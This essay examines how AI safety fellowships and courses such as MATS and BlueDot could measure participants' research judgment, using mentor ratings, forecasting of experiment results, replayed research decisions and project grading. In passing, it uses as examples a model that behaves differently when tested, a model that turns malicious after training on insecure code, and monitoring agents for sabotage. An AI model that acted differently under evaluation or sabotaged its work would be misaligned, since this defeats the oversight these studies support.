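Nobody knows how many applicants had AI help on the taste test, but AI use was probably common elsewhere in the application. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* describes running the cohort's written answers through a commercial detector, which flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). The detector can be wrong, particularly about people who write in a second language and use AI to edit their own words, and it checked application essays, not the taste test. Still, given that figure, it is hard to believe that only 6% of those who took an unsupervised test had help.

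If a course tests participants before and after, even a little AI use could create a false gain. Suppose one participant in five answers the first test alone and scores 51, then uses AI on the second and scores 64. The group's average will rise by nearly 3 points even if nobody's judgment has changed. The same could happen if everyone uses AI on both tests but a better model comes out during the course.

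The flagged scores also raise doubt about what the test rewards. Most AI models did no better than chance in TASTE, yet applicants who apparently relied on such models wrote top-scoring assessments of a research direction. The tasks differ, and some of the flagged applicants may have had excellent judgment of their own. But language models are good at listing plausible objections and alternatives in clear prose. If the graders gave credit for that, an applicant could score well without knowing which objection mattered most.

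Employers have a similar problem. A World Bank research department used to test prospective research assistants by giving them a dataset and a set number of hours to write code at home. The World Bank's *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world* explains that success on this test was long a reasonable proxy, but AI tools are changing the skills researchers need and how to assess them.

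A course could supervise the test or follow it with a ten-minute conversation. If Ben wrote that a proposed experiment needed a control group, a facilitator might ask what he would conclude if the control group gave the same result. He should be able to answer if he understood his own objection. The course could also permit AI and test how participants use it, since they will probably use it in their research. For example, participants might get five AI-generated objections to a proposal and have to choose the one that should stop the project. This would require an answer key, with all the problems of getting experts to agree on one, but participants could no longer pass just by submitting a fluent essay.

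### One impression or four skills

Once a fellow has spent several weeks on a project, the mentor has much better evidence of their research judgment than application answers can provide. Mentors see which experiments fellows propose, how fellows react to strange results and how long they persist with failing ideas. As described earlier, MATS had mentors rate taste separately in 2023. The four ratings it analysed from later cohorts cover domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (commitment to reducing risks from AI). None of these is research judgment, though execution may include some of it.

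Mentors may not often think about judgment as a separate quality. In *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers*, the interviewer listened for mentions of better judgment or research taste when mentors described what distinguished their stronger mentees, but rarely heard any.

Even the four qualities that mentors do rate may not be separate in practice. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* calculates how much of the variance in the ratings the best single underlying factor explains. In four successive cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows, the share was 62%, 60%, 66% and 69%. It would be 25% if the four ratings were unrelated and 100% if they always moved together. If every pair of ratings has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + 3r)/4, so 60% to 69% corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.47 to 0.59.

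MATS interprets this as a halo effect. Suppose Ana fixes a bug that has held up her mentor's project for a week. Her mentor is delighted and rates her highly on execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment. If the form also asked about judgment, her mentor would probably rate her highly on that too, even if she keeps choosing uninformative experiments.

But the qualities may really be correlated. Someone who cares a lot about AI risk has probably read more about it, and someone who knows a subject well should find it easier to do research in it. If so, even perfectly accurate ratings of all four qualities would have a strong common factor.

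MATS's selection process makes the halo reading somewhat more likely. Applicants with poor skills and little commitment rarely get in, so fellows who are weak in one respect tend to be strong in another. That should make the true correlations lower among fellows than among applicants, and 0.47 to 0.59 is high for a group chosen this way.

The second factor explained 21% to 23% of the variance in every cohort, which suggests that mentors do draw at least one real distinction beyond a general impression. If the ratings reflected only a general impression and random error, the three factors after the first would each explain 10% to 13%.

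The coding test also suggests that mentors' ratings reflect more than a halo effect, which alone would have made test scores correlate about equally with each rating. In one cohort, MATS found that test scores had a correlation of −0.12 with mentors' ratings of domain skill but −0.33 with their ratings of mission alignment. The correlations were −0.06 and −0.29 in the cohort before, and 0.08 and −0.14 in the third cohort. Perhaps excellent programmers could get in with less commitment to the cause, and mentors noticed. Each comparison covered only 57 to 71 fellows.

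A second rater would help to settle the matter. Suppose a mentor and a research manager, a MATS staff member who supports fellows' projects, rate the same fellows. If mentors' ratings of execution agree better with the managers' ratings of execution than with the mentors' own ratings of commitment, both raters are probably seeing a real skill. If the reverse is true, each rater is mostly recording a general impression. MATS may have enough data to try this, because some fellows were evaluated by more than one person, though MATS averaged those evaluations for its analysis.

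### What predicts a mentor's rating

If mentors' ratings measured a stable ability, earlier evidence of that ability should partly predict them. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined features such as education, coding scores and, for the later cohorts, reviewers' opinions of each application. These explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in the average of the four ratings in the three cohorts respectively.

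Those percentages overstate how well the features predict, because MATS tested its predictions on the same fellows it had used to make them. With n people, k useless features would explain about k/(n − 1) of the variance by chance, on average. For the first cohort's five features and 57 fellows, that is about 9%, slightly more than MATS found. For the other two cohorts, which had nine features and 67 and 55 fellows, it is about 14% and 17%, so some of the 34% and 26% is probably not due to chance.

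Human review of the applications seems to have been more informative than a simple automated count. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, human reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18% of the variance in two cohorts, while counts of the skills that a language model had labelled familiar, applied or expert explained about 5% and 6%.

The ratings may be hard to predict because they are unreliable, or because fellows' performance depends on their project and how well they suit their mentor. Fellows may also look too similar in their applications to tell apart. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* shows that grades for fellows' research plans barely tracked mentors' ratings either.

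Mentors' ratings are also a poor guide to whether a programme is getting better. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for four successive cohorts. The fellows may have been about equally good each time. Or they may have improved while average ratings stayed flat, because mentors who had supervised several strong fellows expected more of the next one.

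### Should the research continue?

In summer 2023, MATS asked mentors how strongly they supported a scholar's research continuing, taking into account their ratings of the scholar's depth, breadth and taste. A 1 meant the mentor would be fine if the research stopped, a 5 meant they were on the fence, and a 10 meant they would be very disappointed if it stopped. The average was 8.1. Mentors gave 94% of scholars at least a 7, including 28% who got a 9 and 18% who got a 10.

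A reader objected to the 94% figure in MATS's summary. He argued that people generally treat a 7 or 8 as neutral, so the result was closer to "6% of scholars failed" than to 94% having succeeded. MATS replied that the scale's wording made 5 the neutral answer. Another reader responded that people inflate scores regardless of the labels. He thought it was a good result that 46% of scholars got a 9 or 10, but said the summary seemed to oversell it.

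One of the mentors then said they had given plenty of 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was very obviously justified. So the critics were wrong about at least one mentor's 7s. But if a 7 from this mentor means excitement and a 7 from another means polite doubt, nobody can compare two scholars' scores to tell who did better. Asking mentors to rank their own fellows would avoid this, but would not help much in a programme like summer 2026's, which had nearly as many mentors as fellows.

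Mentors also have reasons to be generous. MATS (2026) told prospective applicants that an application for a funded extension depends partly on the mentor's endorsement, so a fellow can lose 6 to 12 months of support if the mentor has a low opinion of them. The question is also about the research, which in 2023 was often the mentor's own idea. A mentor might strongly want a project to continue while thinking that the scholar had contributed little judgment.

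MATS asked the mentors of its winter 2023–24 cohort a similar question, and the average rating was again 8.1. It also asked what each scholar could achieve within the next year. MATS reported that mentors thought 77% of the 56 scholars they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new AI safety research organisation.

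These answers are more useful than an 8 out of 10 because they name specific events. MATS could look up which scholars went on to publish such a paper and compare them with those whose mentors expected it. A scholar who could have founded an organisation may not have wanted to, so a mentor who said "could" was not necessarily wrong if the scholar never founded one. If MATS had asked mentors for the probability that each scholar would do these things, it could also have scored the mentors' judgment.

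## Forecasting results and choosing the next experiment

Expert keys and mentors' ratings both rely on people who may be wrong. Organisers can avoid relying on opinion by asking participants to predict the results of real experiments. For example, Ana and Ben might read about an experiment that a team has finished but not published, and each estimate the probability that it found an effect. The result shows whose forecast was closer, even if it surprises every expert.

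Experts can agree with one another and still predict no better than chance. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the results of A/B tests, which show two versions of a web page to different visitors to find out which works better. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. But their average agreement was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Statistically, the 15 experts were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Web design differs a lot from AI safety, but an organiser who had built an answer key from these experts' opinions would have found it fairly consistent and had no way of knowing that it was useless.

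### Setting and scoring the questions

The organiser first collects experiments whose results participants can't look up, because they are unpublished or only a few days old. For each one, she describes the set-up and writes a question with a definite answer, such as "Will the team with the interpretability tool find the hidden goal in at least three of the five models?" "Will the tool help?" would be too vague. Participants write down their probabilities, and she reveals the results once everyone has submitted a forecast. She can score these forecasts within weeks, unlike estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

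It matters that the results stay hidden from the organiser while forecasts are collected, because an organiser who knows them may hint at them. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) collected forecasts of their own economics experiment before looking at the full results.

Good questions are also expensive to write. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of experts' time on the 405 questions in *SciPredict*, which cover experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. That is about 18 hours per question, including several rounds of review.

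The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a participant forecasts that five experiments will succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two succeed. Her squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.67, so her Brier score is 0.67/5 = 0.134. A perfect score is 0, and someone who forecasts 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

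Lower scores are better, and participants get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Ben believes an experiment has a 70% chance of success and says so, his expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If he says 100% instead, it rises to 0.30.

### Calibration and telling results apart

Nearly three-quarters of the participant's error in the five-question example comes from her one forecast of 0.7. Her AUC is still a perfect 1, because she gave both successes a higher probability than any of the failures. AUC measures only discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The Brier score also depends on calibration, which means that events a person calls 70% likely, for example, happen about 70% of the time.

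Suppose Ana and Ben forecast ten experiments, of which five succeed. Ana gives every experiment a 50% chance of success. She is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the experiments apart, and she scores 0.25. Ben gives a 90% chance to the five that succeed and a 60% chance to the five that fail. He is too optimistic, but he can tell a promising experiment from a poor one, and he scores 0.185. Ben could correct his optimism after seeing a few results, while Ana would have to learn something about the experiments.

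A course could improve Brier scores without teaching anyone to tell which experiments will succeed. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* notes that only 10–20% of the experiments experts design at Google and Bing improve their main measure. If 20% of the experiments in a test succeed, a participant who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who always says 20% scores 0.16, which is better. Participants could therefore improve their scores considerably after hearing in a lecture how often experiments fail. To guard against this, organisers can also report the AUC and compare participants with someone who gives the same answer to every question. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), for example, forecasts of the direction of a result were right in 65 of 111 cases, but always predicting an improvement would have been right in 64.

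Researchers also benefit from knowing which results they can predict, because they can then spend their time on the others. The experts who answered the SciPredict questions were right only about 20% of the time. But they also rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment, and Sehwag and colleagues found that accuracy rose from about 5% for the results rated least predictable to about 80% for those rated most predictable. Since overall accuracy was only about 20%, the experts can't have rated many results most predictable, so the 80% figure may be based on few answers.

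In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), neuroscientists were also more likely to be right when they were confident. Confidence was no help in the A/B tests, where the experts' high-confidence predictions were right 49.3% of the time. An organiser therefore can't assume that participants who sound sure of their forecasts are more likely to be right.

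### How well AI researchers predict results

The evidence closest to AI safety comes from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of methods from the same conference paper, such as two ways of getting a model to break its own rules, and asked which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, including alignment and reasoning. Two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic. The researchers judged 45 pairs in all and spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

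A majority vote of the five researchers on each topic was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). With so few pairs, the true accuracy of such a panel could be from about 34% to 64%, so the panel may have a little skill but is unlikely to have much.

Wen and colleagues also report a figure of 60% for the best researcher on each topic, but they used the same pairs to pick the best researchers and to score them. With about nine pairs per topic, luck has a large effect. If five people each answered nine questions by tossing a coin, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average. The 60% is therefore no evidence that any of the researchers could predict results. The researchers' 75% agreement with their own majority is also inflated, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. Five coin-tossers would agree with theirs 69% of the time.

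Mathematical complexity often misled the researchers, who preferred the more mathematical idea in pairs where it turned out to be worse. A course could warn participants about this, then test them on such pairs to see whether the warning worked.

The results were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. The model was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585, while models without this training did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that small models trained on such comparisons match or beat leading general models. Wen and colleagues could not rule out that their system relied on superficial patterns, but it had learned from thousands of answers, far more than researchers get from their own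 projects. Participants could practise on hundreds of pairs and see each answer immediately, though only randomised trials of forecasting training can show how much people gain from such practice.

Even an answer taken from a published table can be wrong. Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract the results, and people who checked a sample of 400 found errors in 11%. The most common error was misreading whether a higher or lower score was better. After four rounds of checks, the error rate fell to 2.5%.

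### Experts and novices

Unlike Wen and colleagues, DellaVigna and Pope tested beginners. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and gave each of 18 groups a different reason to try hard, such as a bonus or a donation to charity. They told forecasters how three of the groups had performed and asked them to predict the average score in each of the other 15. The forecasters were 208 academics, 147 PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers.

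The academics' forecasts were closer to the true scores than those of the undergraduates, business students and online workers, who mostly guessed too low for all 15 groups. But the academics were no better at ranking the groups. The correlation between a person's ranking and the true one averaged about 0.4 for the academics and for each of those three kinds of forecaster, and the PhD students did slightly better. Expertise helped people predict how hard the workers would try overall, but not which incentives would work best.

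Among the academics, full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Academics with more citations were no more accurate than their colleagues, although the academics had expected them to be. Having written a paper on the topic didn't improve accuracy either.

People's accuracy on some questions was the best predictor of their accuracy on others. DellaVigna and Pope used this, along with measures of effort and confidence, to select the top 20% of undergraduates and PhD students. These students beat the academics by 15% on forecasts that were not used to select them. Forecasting ability therefore seems reasonably stable, at least within one kind of task, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to test it.

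Organisers should score each participant as well as the group, because averaging cancels out people's separate errors. The average forecast of all the academics was off by 93 points, while the typical academic was off by 169, and 96% of them did worse than the average forecast. A course could therefore report an excellent average forecast even if hardly any participants could forecast well alone.

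In other studies, people predicted whether a published finding would hold up when another team repeated the experiment. This tests whether they can tell strong evidence from weak, which is part of research judgment. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled forecasts of 103 such replications in the social and behavioural sciences and found that researchers have useful information about which findings will replicate. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, groups that discussed each claim were right on 84% of 25 studies. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, average forecasts correlated at 0.48 with the outcomes of 26 replications.

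Forecasters of replications have an advantage, however, because they can see the original result. A finding that only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance is less likely to hold up. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that 39 researchers could predict the results for 22 new hypotheses, where they had no earlier result to go on. The small sample or the unfamiliar kind of statistics used in the studies could also explain this. Still, a participant could do well on replications by learning to distrust marginal results, which is useful but would not help her choose between two experiments that nobody has done yet.

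Experience does not seem to help much with predicting whether claims replicate either. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, beginners correctly classified 69% of claims and more experienced people 61%, but the two groups did about equally well on the study's main measure of accuracy.

In cancer research, experience had mixed effects. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to forecast the results of replications of six mouse studies. On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a replication would find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five replications with results found one. The experts' mean Brier score, which also covers their forecasts of effect size, was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they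 would have scored by answering 50% every time.

On the three studies that both groups forecast, the experts scored 0.43 for statistical significance and the trainees 0.51, but both scored 0.25 for effect size. Experts with more influential publications did somewhat better, while those who were more confident or had worked on the specific topic did worse. But all five replications failed, so anyone naturally pessimistic would have scored well, and the study can't show whether experts could tell a sound finding from an unsound one.

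A common way to check a test is to see whether people known to have the skill score higher. Forecasting tests mostly fail this check, because experienced researchers only sometimes do better than beginners, and mainly at judging how often or how strongly things work. Either experience does little for research judgment, or these tests don't measure most of what experienced researchers are good at. Either way, an organiser can't count on participants' scores rising as they become better researchers.

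### What forecasts leave out

Questions with quick answers tend to be narrow. Within a month, Ana can find out whether one method of monitoring an AI agent caught more sabotage than another on a particular benchmark. But if she is deciding whether to spend three years on monitoring, it matters more whether monitoring will still work on much more capable models, and she can't find that out in a month.

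Questions taken from published papers also come from a biased sample. Researchers seldom publish a new method that performs worse than the old one, so a participant could do well by always choosing the newer method. Wen and colleagues checked their AI system for this shortcut and found that it was about as accurate when the older idea won. An organiser can make the shortcut useless by including equal numbers of pairs in which the newer and older methods won. But the questions would still omit projects that failed and were never published, where a researcher most needs to know when to stop.

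Wen and colleagues partly got around this with 33 unpublished comparisons, in which researchers had tested each new idea whether or not it looked likely to succeed. Their system was right on 21, which is promising but could be luck.

Participants may also have read the paper a question comes from. Wen and colleagues asked their researchers about this and dropped three of 225 answers. The problem is worse when a course tests people before and after, because the course is partly meant to get them to read papers. Suppose Ana guesses on 30 pairs at the start and gets 15 right. If she has read the papers behind six of the 30 pairs in the final test and still guesses on the rest, she can expect to get 18 right without having learned to predict results.

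The biggest problem is that the easiest experiments to predict are often the least worth doing. At the start of their course, for example, Ana and Ben chose between two experiments. The model had a 90% chance of passing Ana's long safety test, whether or not it behaved differently when tested. A well-calibrated forecaster would say 90% and expect a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). Ben's paired comparison had a 35% chance of finding a gap, so the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.23. Ana's experiment gives a much better score, even though she would learn nothing from doing it.

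The ranking of the two experiments reverses if the forecast is about whether the model behaves differently when tested, which is what Ana and Ben want to know. At even odds, their expected Brier score on that question is 0.25, and Ana's test would not change it. Ben's comparison would move his estimate to 86% or 31%, depending on the result, and lower his expected score to about 0.18.

An organiser could test for this by asking for two forecasts of each experiment, one assuming the worry is right and one assuming it is wrong. For Ana's test, both answers should be 90%, so the test is uninformative. For Ben's comparison, they are 60% and 10%. To score these answers, someone would have to run the experiments on models whose behaviour is already known, such as one trained to behave well only during tests and one without that training.

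### Citations as the answer

Importance is harder to score than success. *TastyBench*, an early research update on testing AI models' research taste, distinguishes strategic taste, which includes choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which includes designing an experiment. It uses a paper's citation rate as a rough measure of whether the researchers chose a good problem.

The developers found 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from early 2024, each with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed better training methods for mathematics, coding and reasoning. They fitted a straight line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months and ranked the papers by slope, which they call citation velocity. A paper that gains 150 citations at a steady rate over 15 months has a velocity of 10 a month. They then showed AI models short descriptions of two papers at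 a time, without the results, and asked which project to pursue. They used the models' choices to rank the papers again and compared the two rankings.

The 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 did about equally badly, even when they were told that only citation velocity mattered. When Gemini could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often reveal something about the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking.

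The developers call citation velocity a flawed measure and suspect it may reflect a team's computing power, or how well known its members were, more than the quality of the idea. All 38 papers were also published successes, so the ranking doesn't test whether a model would recognise an idea that was going to fail. No people took the test, so nobody knows whether humans can do it. A course could easily find out by giving participants the same descriptions.

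Citations would probably be an even worse guide in AI safety. TastyBench's developers like citation velocity partly because it favours methods that other researchers can quickly use. A paper showing that a popular safety method doesn't work might keep dozens of people from wasting a year on it, but get few citations because researchers have moved on.

A reader of TastyBench suggested another test. The test-taker would read a description of the state of a research area on a certain date and propose about five topics to work on next, which would then be compared with what researchers went on to do. The developers found the idea interesting but pointed out the obvious weakness that it assumes researchers did the right things.

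### Replaying a real decision

The same approach works better on a smaller scale, where it is easier to see how a decision turned out. An organiser can show participants the record of a finished project up to a point where the researcher had to make a choice, then ask what they would do next. This is closer to real research than forecasting is, because participants have to think of the experiment themselves.

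*When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, describes a test of this kind for AI models. Anthropic searched records of its researchers working with its Claude models on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work. It showed various models everything up to each moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It preferred the step from Anthropic's best model from November 2025 51% of the time, and the step from its best model from April 2026 64% of the time.

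Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison of models and people is unfair, because it picked moments when the person had chosen badly. It also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been good, and in those the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The second set is a useful check that the judge did not simply favor suggestions from AI.

A course would need to mix detours with sound decisions. Suppose participants see ten of each and say each time whether the researcher should continue or try something else. Ana would change course in nine of the detours and eight of the sound cases, and Ben in seven of the detours and two of the sound cases. If the organiser counted only the detours, Ana would win by nine to seven. Over all 20 cases, Ana is right 11 times and Ben 15 times, because Ana objects to nearly everything. An exercise like this directly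 tests the ability to decide when to stop, which none of the forecasting studies measured.

Measuring progress would take many cases, however. Even with 129 moments, the models' rise from 51% to 64% is only about twice the standard error, if the two results are treated as separate samples. At ten minutes a case, a participant would need more than 20 hours to complete 129 cases once.

The judge in Anthropic's test also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out. A sensible choice can fail through bad luck, and a judge who knows that it failed will tend to think it was a bad one. The judge didn't know what would have happened if the researcher had followed the model's suggestion, because nobody tried it. An organiser could have two people judge each answer, one who knows the outcome and one who doesn't, and look closely at the cases where they disagree.

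Organisers can create similar exercises from published safety papers, without access to anyone's private records. Suppose a paper's main finding is that a model trained to write insecure code starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The organiser shows participants this finding, hides the rest of the paper, and asks for the five experiments they would do next. A good answer might be to train the same model on secure code. If it also becomes malicious, the security flaws were not the cause. The organiser counts how many of the experiments in the hidden part of the paper each participant proposed, ignoring what results they expected.

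The limit of five matters because someone who lists 60 experiments will include several of the right ones without having to decide which are important. Scores will depend heavily on the paper. Most careful researchers would think of the secure-code experiment, but few would guess that a paper also tests an unrelated training technique that its authors knew well. Organisers would therefore have to balance the difficulty of the first and last tests, as with proposals.

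A participant may also propose an excellent experiment that the original researchers never thought of, and would get no credit for it. The best remedy is to run the experiment. This used to be far too expensive for a course, but Anthropic now says that running an experiment takes almost no human time, though it still requires computing power. For small experiments, an AI agent could run both the participant's experiment and the published one, and the organiser could then compare what each revealed.

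## Course projects and later research output

Many courses and fellowships already ask participants to do a research project, so organisers could judge that project instead of setting a test. A project lasts for weeks and requires real decisions that a test can only imitate. But a reader of the finished report sees only the results of those decisions, and the results also depend on programming, writing and other people's help.

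### Twenty-hour projects at BlueDot

BlueDot's June 2024 AI alignment course ended with a five-week project phase, in which participants had about 20 hours to produce a piece of work on AI safety. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 50% of participants submitted a project and that 56% of the submissions counted as high-quality. So 28% of all participants submitted a high-quality project, compared with 15% on the course that began in March.

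In June 2024, BlueDot advertised for project judges for the first time, having previously relied on its own staff, facilitators and contacts. Applicants took a short test, judging a project and writing feedback. For the early 2025 round, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Project Judge* offered £30 an hour and estimated that each project would take 15 to 30 minutes to review. In half an hour, a judge can tell whether a report makes sense but can't repeat the experiment. Judges had to understand core AI safety concepts, but they could have learned these by facilitating the course rather than by doing research.

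The judges scored projects on three scales, which Jones (2024), in *AI alignment project evaluation criteria*, sets out in full. These are the lowest, middle and highest levels:

| Scale | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | The main takeaways are unclear | Clear question or goal, clearly presented | Also easy to read, with something special about the presentation |
| Relevance to the safety of advanced AI | Mostly unrelated | Clearly related to the core concerns | Also explains its relevance, and fills a gap or has a strong theory of change |
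| Research quality | Rushed or poorly executed | A new approach or insight, even if modest | The judge would send it to people in the area, or be excited to work with its author |

Reaching the top of the relevance scale takes the most research judgment, because a participant has to explain what existing work is missing and why it matters. Stating a clear question also takes some judgment. Most of the other requirements concern writing, effort and originality. No level on any scale depends on whether the experiment could have answered the question, what else the participant considered, or whether they stopped at the right time.

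Suppose Ana and Ben each carry out the experiment they chose at the start of their course. Ana asks a model ten thousand more safety questions and presents the results in beautiful interactive charts. She gets 5 for communication, 4 for relevance (explaining why the problem matters), and 2 for research quality, because her experiment took effort but revealed nothing new. Ben writes a plain report on his paired comparison and gets 3 for communication, 5 for relevance, and 3 for research quality. If BlueDot adds up the scores, they both get 11.

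The share of submissions rated high-quality rose from 42% in March to 56% in June, but the rise is hard to interpret. Jones does not say what score made a project high-quality. The judges were different in June, and participants had new templates for their proposals and write-ups, along with samples of good projects. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* explains that BlueDot had also decided to focus on communication in the project phase, and communication is one of the three scales. For a later round, BlueDot Impact's *Alignment project guidance* encouraged participants to think about the judging criteria when writing up. Telling people what makes a strong report is good practice, but someone who learns that a score of 5 requires a gap in existing work can add a paragraph about a gap without having chosen the project because of it.

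Jones also thought that most participants' research taste, which he defines as the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, had gone from "poor" to "okay". He judged this mainly from the submitted projects, and few course organisers have tried to judge research taste from participants' work. But participants submitted their projects at the end of the course, so Jones had no earlier projects of theirs for comparison. He thinks the proposal template helped a lot. A template can improve a project by prompting its author to state a question, but the author may still forget to do so next time.

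The other half of the participants submitted nothing. Some may have been right to stop after finding that their idea would not work. A participant can get BlueDot's top relevance score for explaining in writing why a safety technique failed, but many people who abandon an idea in the third week of a five-week project will not write it up.

Participants also complained that 20 hours was too short and that they needed more help with research engineering. If a project is unfinished, a judge can't easily tell whether the participant chose badly or spent ten hours on a bug. Choosing a project that is far too big is poor judgment, but several of BlueDot's example ideas were too big for a beginner.

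More recent assessments are less detailed. AI Safety Book's *Featured Projects* names the best projects from two 2025 cohorts of another course, including a method for detecting attacks on groups of AI agents and a forecast of China's computing capacity, but gives no scores. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* assesses a research fellowship's projects in prose. For example, it describes one fellow's work as solid progress "aligned with his existing trajectory". Such descriptions can convey where an idea came from, which scores can't, but they are hard to compare between fellows.

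BlueDot now runs a separate 25-hour project course. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, an AI safety expert regularly checks in with participants to "debug your approach, validate extension ideas, and give rapid feedback". This should help participants learn, but it makes their projects a worse measure of their own judgment. If the expert talks Ana out of the long safety test in the first week, she may submit a much better project than the one she would have chosen alone.

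### Research plans and talks at MATS

MATS grades scholars' research plans as well as their finished work. Halfway through the summer 2023 programme, each scholar had to describe a threat model (how AI might cause harm), a theory of change, and a project with specific goals and deadlines. A MATS staff member and seven alumni graded the plans, which averaged 74 out of 100. Scholars lost more points on the threat model and theory of change than on the project.

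The threat model and theory of change explain why a problem is worth working on. Many scholars had not chosen their problem, so the low marks on these sections do not necessarily mean that they were worse at choosing research than at planning it. Scholars whose mentors had assigned their project had to justify the mentor's choice, and may have done so badly even if they had excellent ideas of their own. Some scholars also neglected the plan because they already had funding or did not want an extension, and some mentors told scholars to work on their research instead.

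At the end of the programme, scholars gave ten-minute talks, which their peers marked out of 50 for "what", 30 for "why" and 20 for style. The average total was 86 out of 100. A scholar could get 70 with no marks for "why", the part most closely related to choosing a problem.

MATS has kept grading plans but warns against comparing average grades between cohorts because the marking schemes differ. It instead checked whether fellows with higher-graded plans did better than others in the same cohort. The correlation between plan grades and mentors' ratings was 0.23 in winter 2024–25, 0.11 in summer 2025 and 0.06 in the next cohort. For later publication, the correlations were 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04. With 72 to 100 fellows in each comparison, the standard error is about 0.1, so only the 0.23 correlation gives much reason to think there is a relationship.

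One explanation is that the grades are mostly noise. Another, which MATS also suggests, is that the graders were looking for something that mentors do not rate, such as how far the research would reduce risks from AI. In that case, a fellow could deserve a high grade for a plan that neither impressed their mentor nor led to a paper. MATS could estimate how much of the variation is noise by having two people grade the same plans separately. If their grades hardly agreed, there would be little point in testing what else the grades predict.

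### How many publish

If organisers wait longer, participants have more time to publish research, but it is harder to trace them all. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS found that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with no formal peer review. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the share of all alumni who had published could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the others had, to 85%, if they all had.

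MATS also followed up the scholars who took part in its extension from April to July 2024. Around 75% published their results as a paper, a post or code. In its summary, MATS says that 57% of these got a paper into a conference, but in the main text it says that 57% of all the scholars had a peer-reviewed paper. The share of the whole cohort with such a paper is therefore either 43% or 57%. About five months after the extension, 18 of the 36 scholars answered the follow-up questions, and MATS warns that they may not represent the rest.

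By 2026 MATS had a better source, a record of alumni's papers and citations that does not rely on alumni replying to a survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives these figures, with fellows who stayed for an extension listed separately:

| Cohort | Published, no extension | Published, with extension | Mean citations, without and with extension |
|---|---|---|---|
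| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 41.7 and 45.9 |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 33.0 and 37.8 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 10.3 and 18.9 |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 0.9 and 8.3 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 12 of 87 (14%) | – | 2.2 |

Alumni surveys may overstate how many participants publish. All ten people from the winter 2023–24 group who answered MATS's late 2025 alumni survey said they had published, but the record shows papers for 33 of 51 people in that group, or 65%. Respondents may have counted posts that are missing from the record, but people who have published are also more likely to reply.

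The figures at the bottom of the table are low mostly because the latest fellows had less time to publish. MATS estimates that they had had about six months, compared with about two years for those from summer 2024. Comparing the two groups directly would make the programme appear to have declined sharply.

In every MATS cohort where some fellows stayed for an extension and others didn't, those who stayed were more likely to publish. They had more time and support, but MATS had also chosen them partly for their research plans and their mentors' endorsements. The difference therefore can't show how the extra months affected their publishing, let alone their research judgment.

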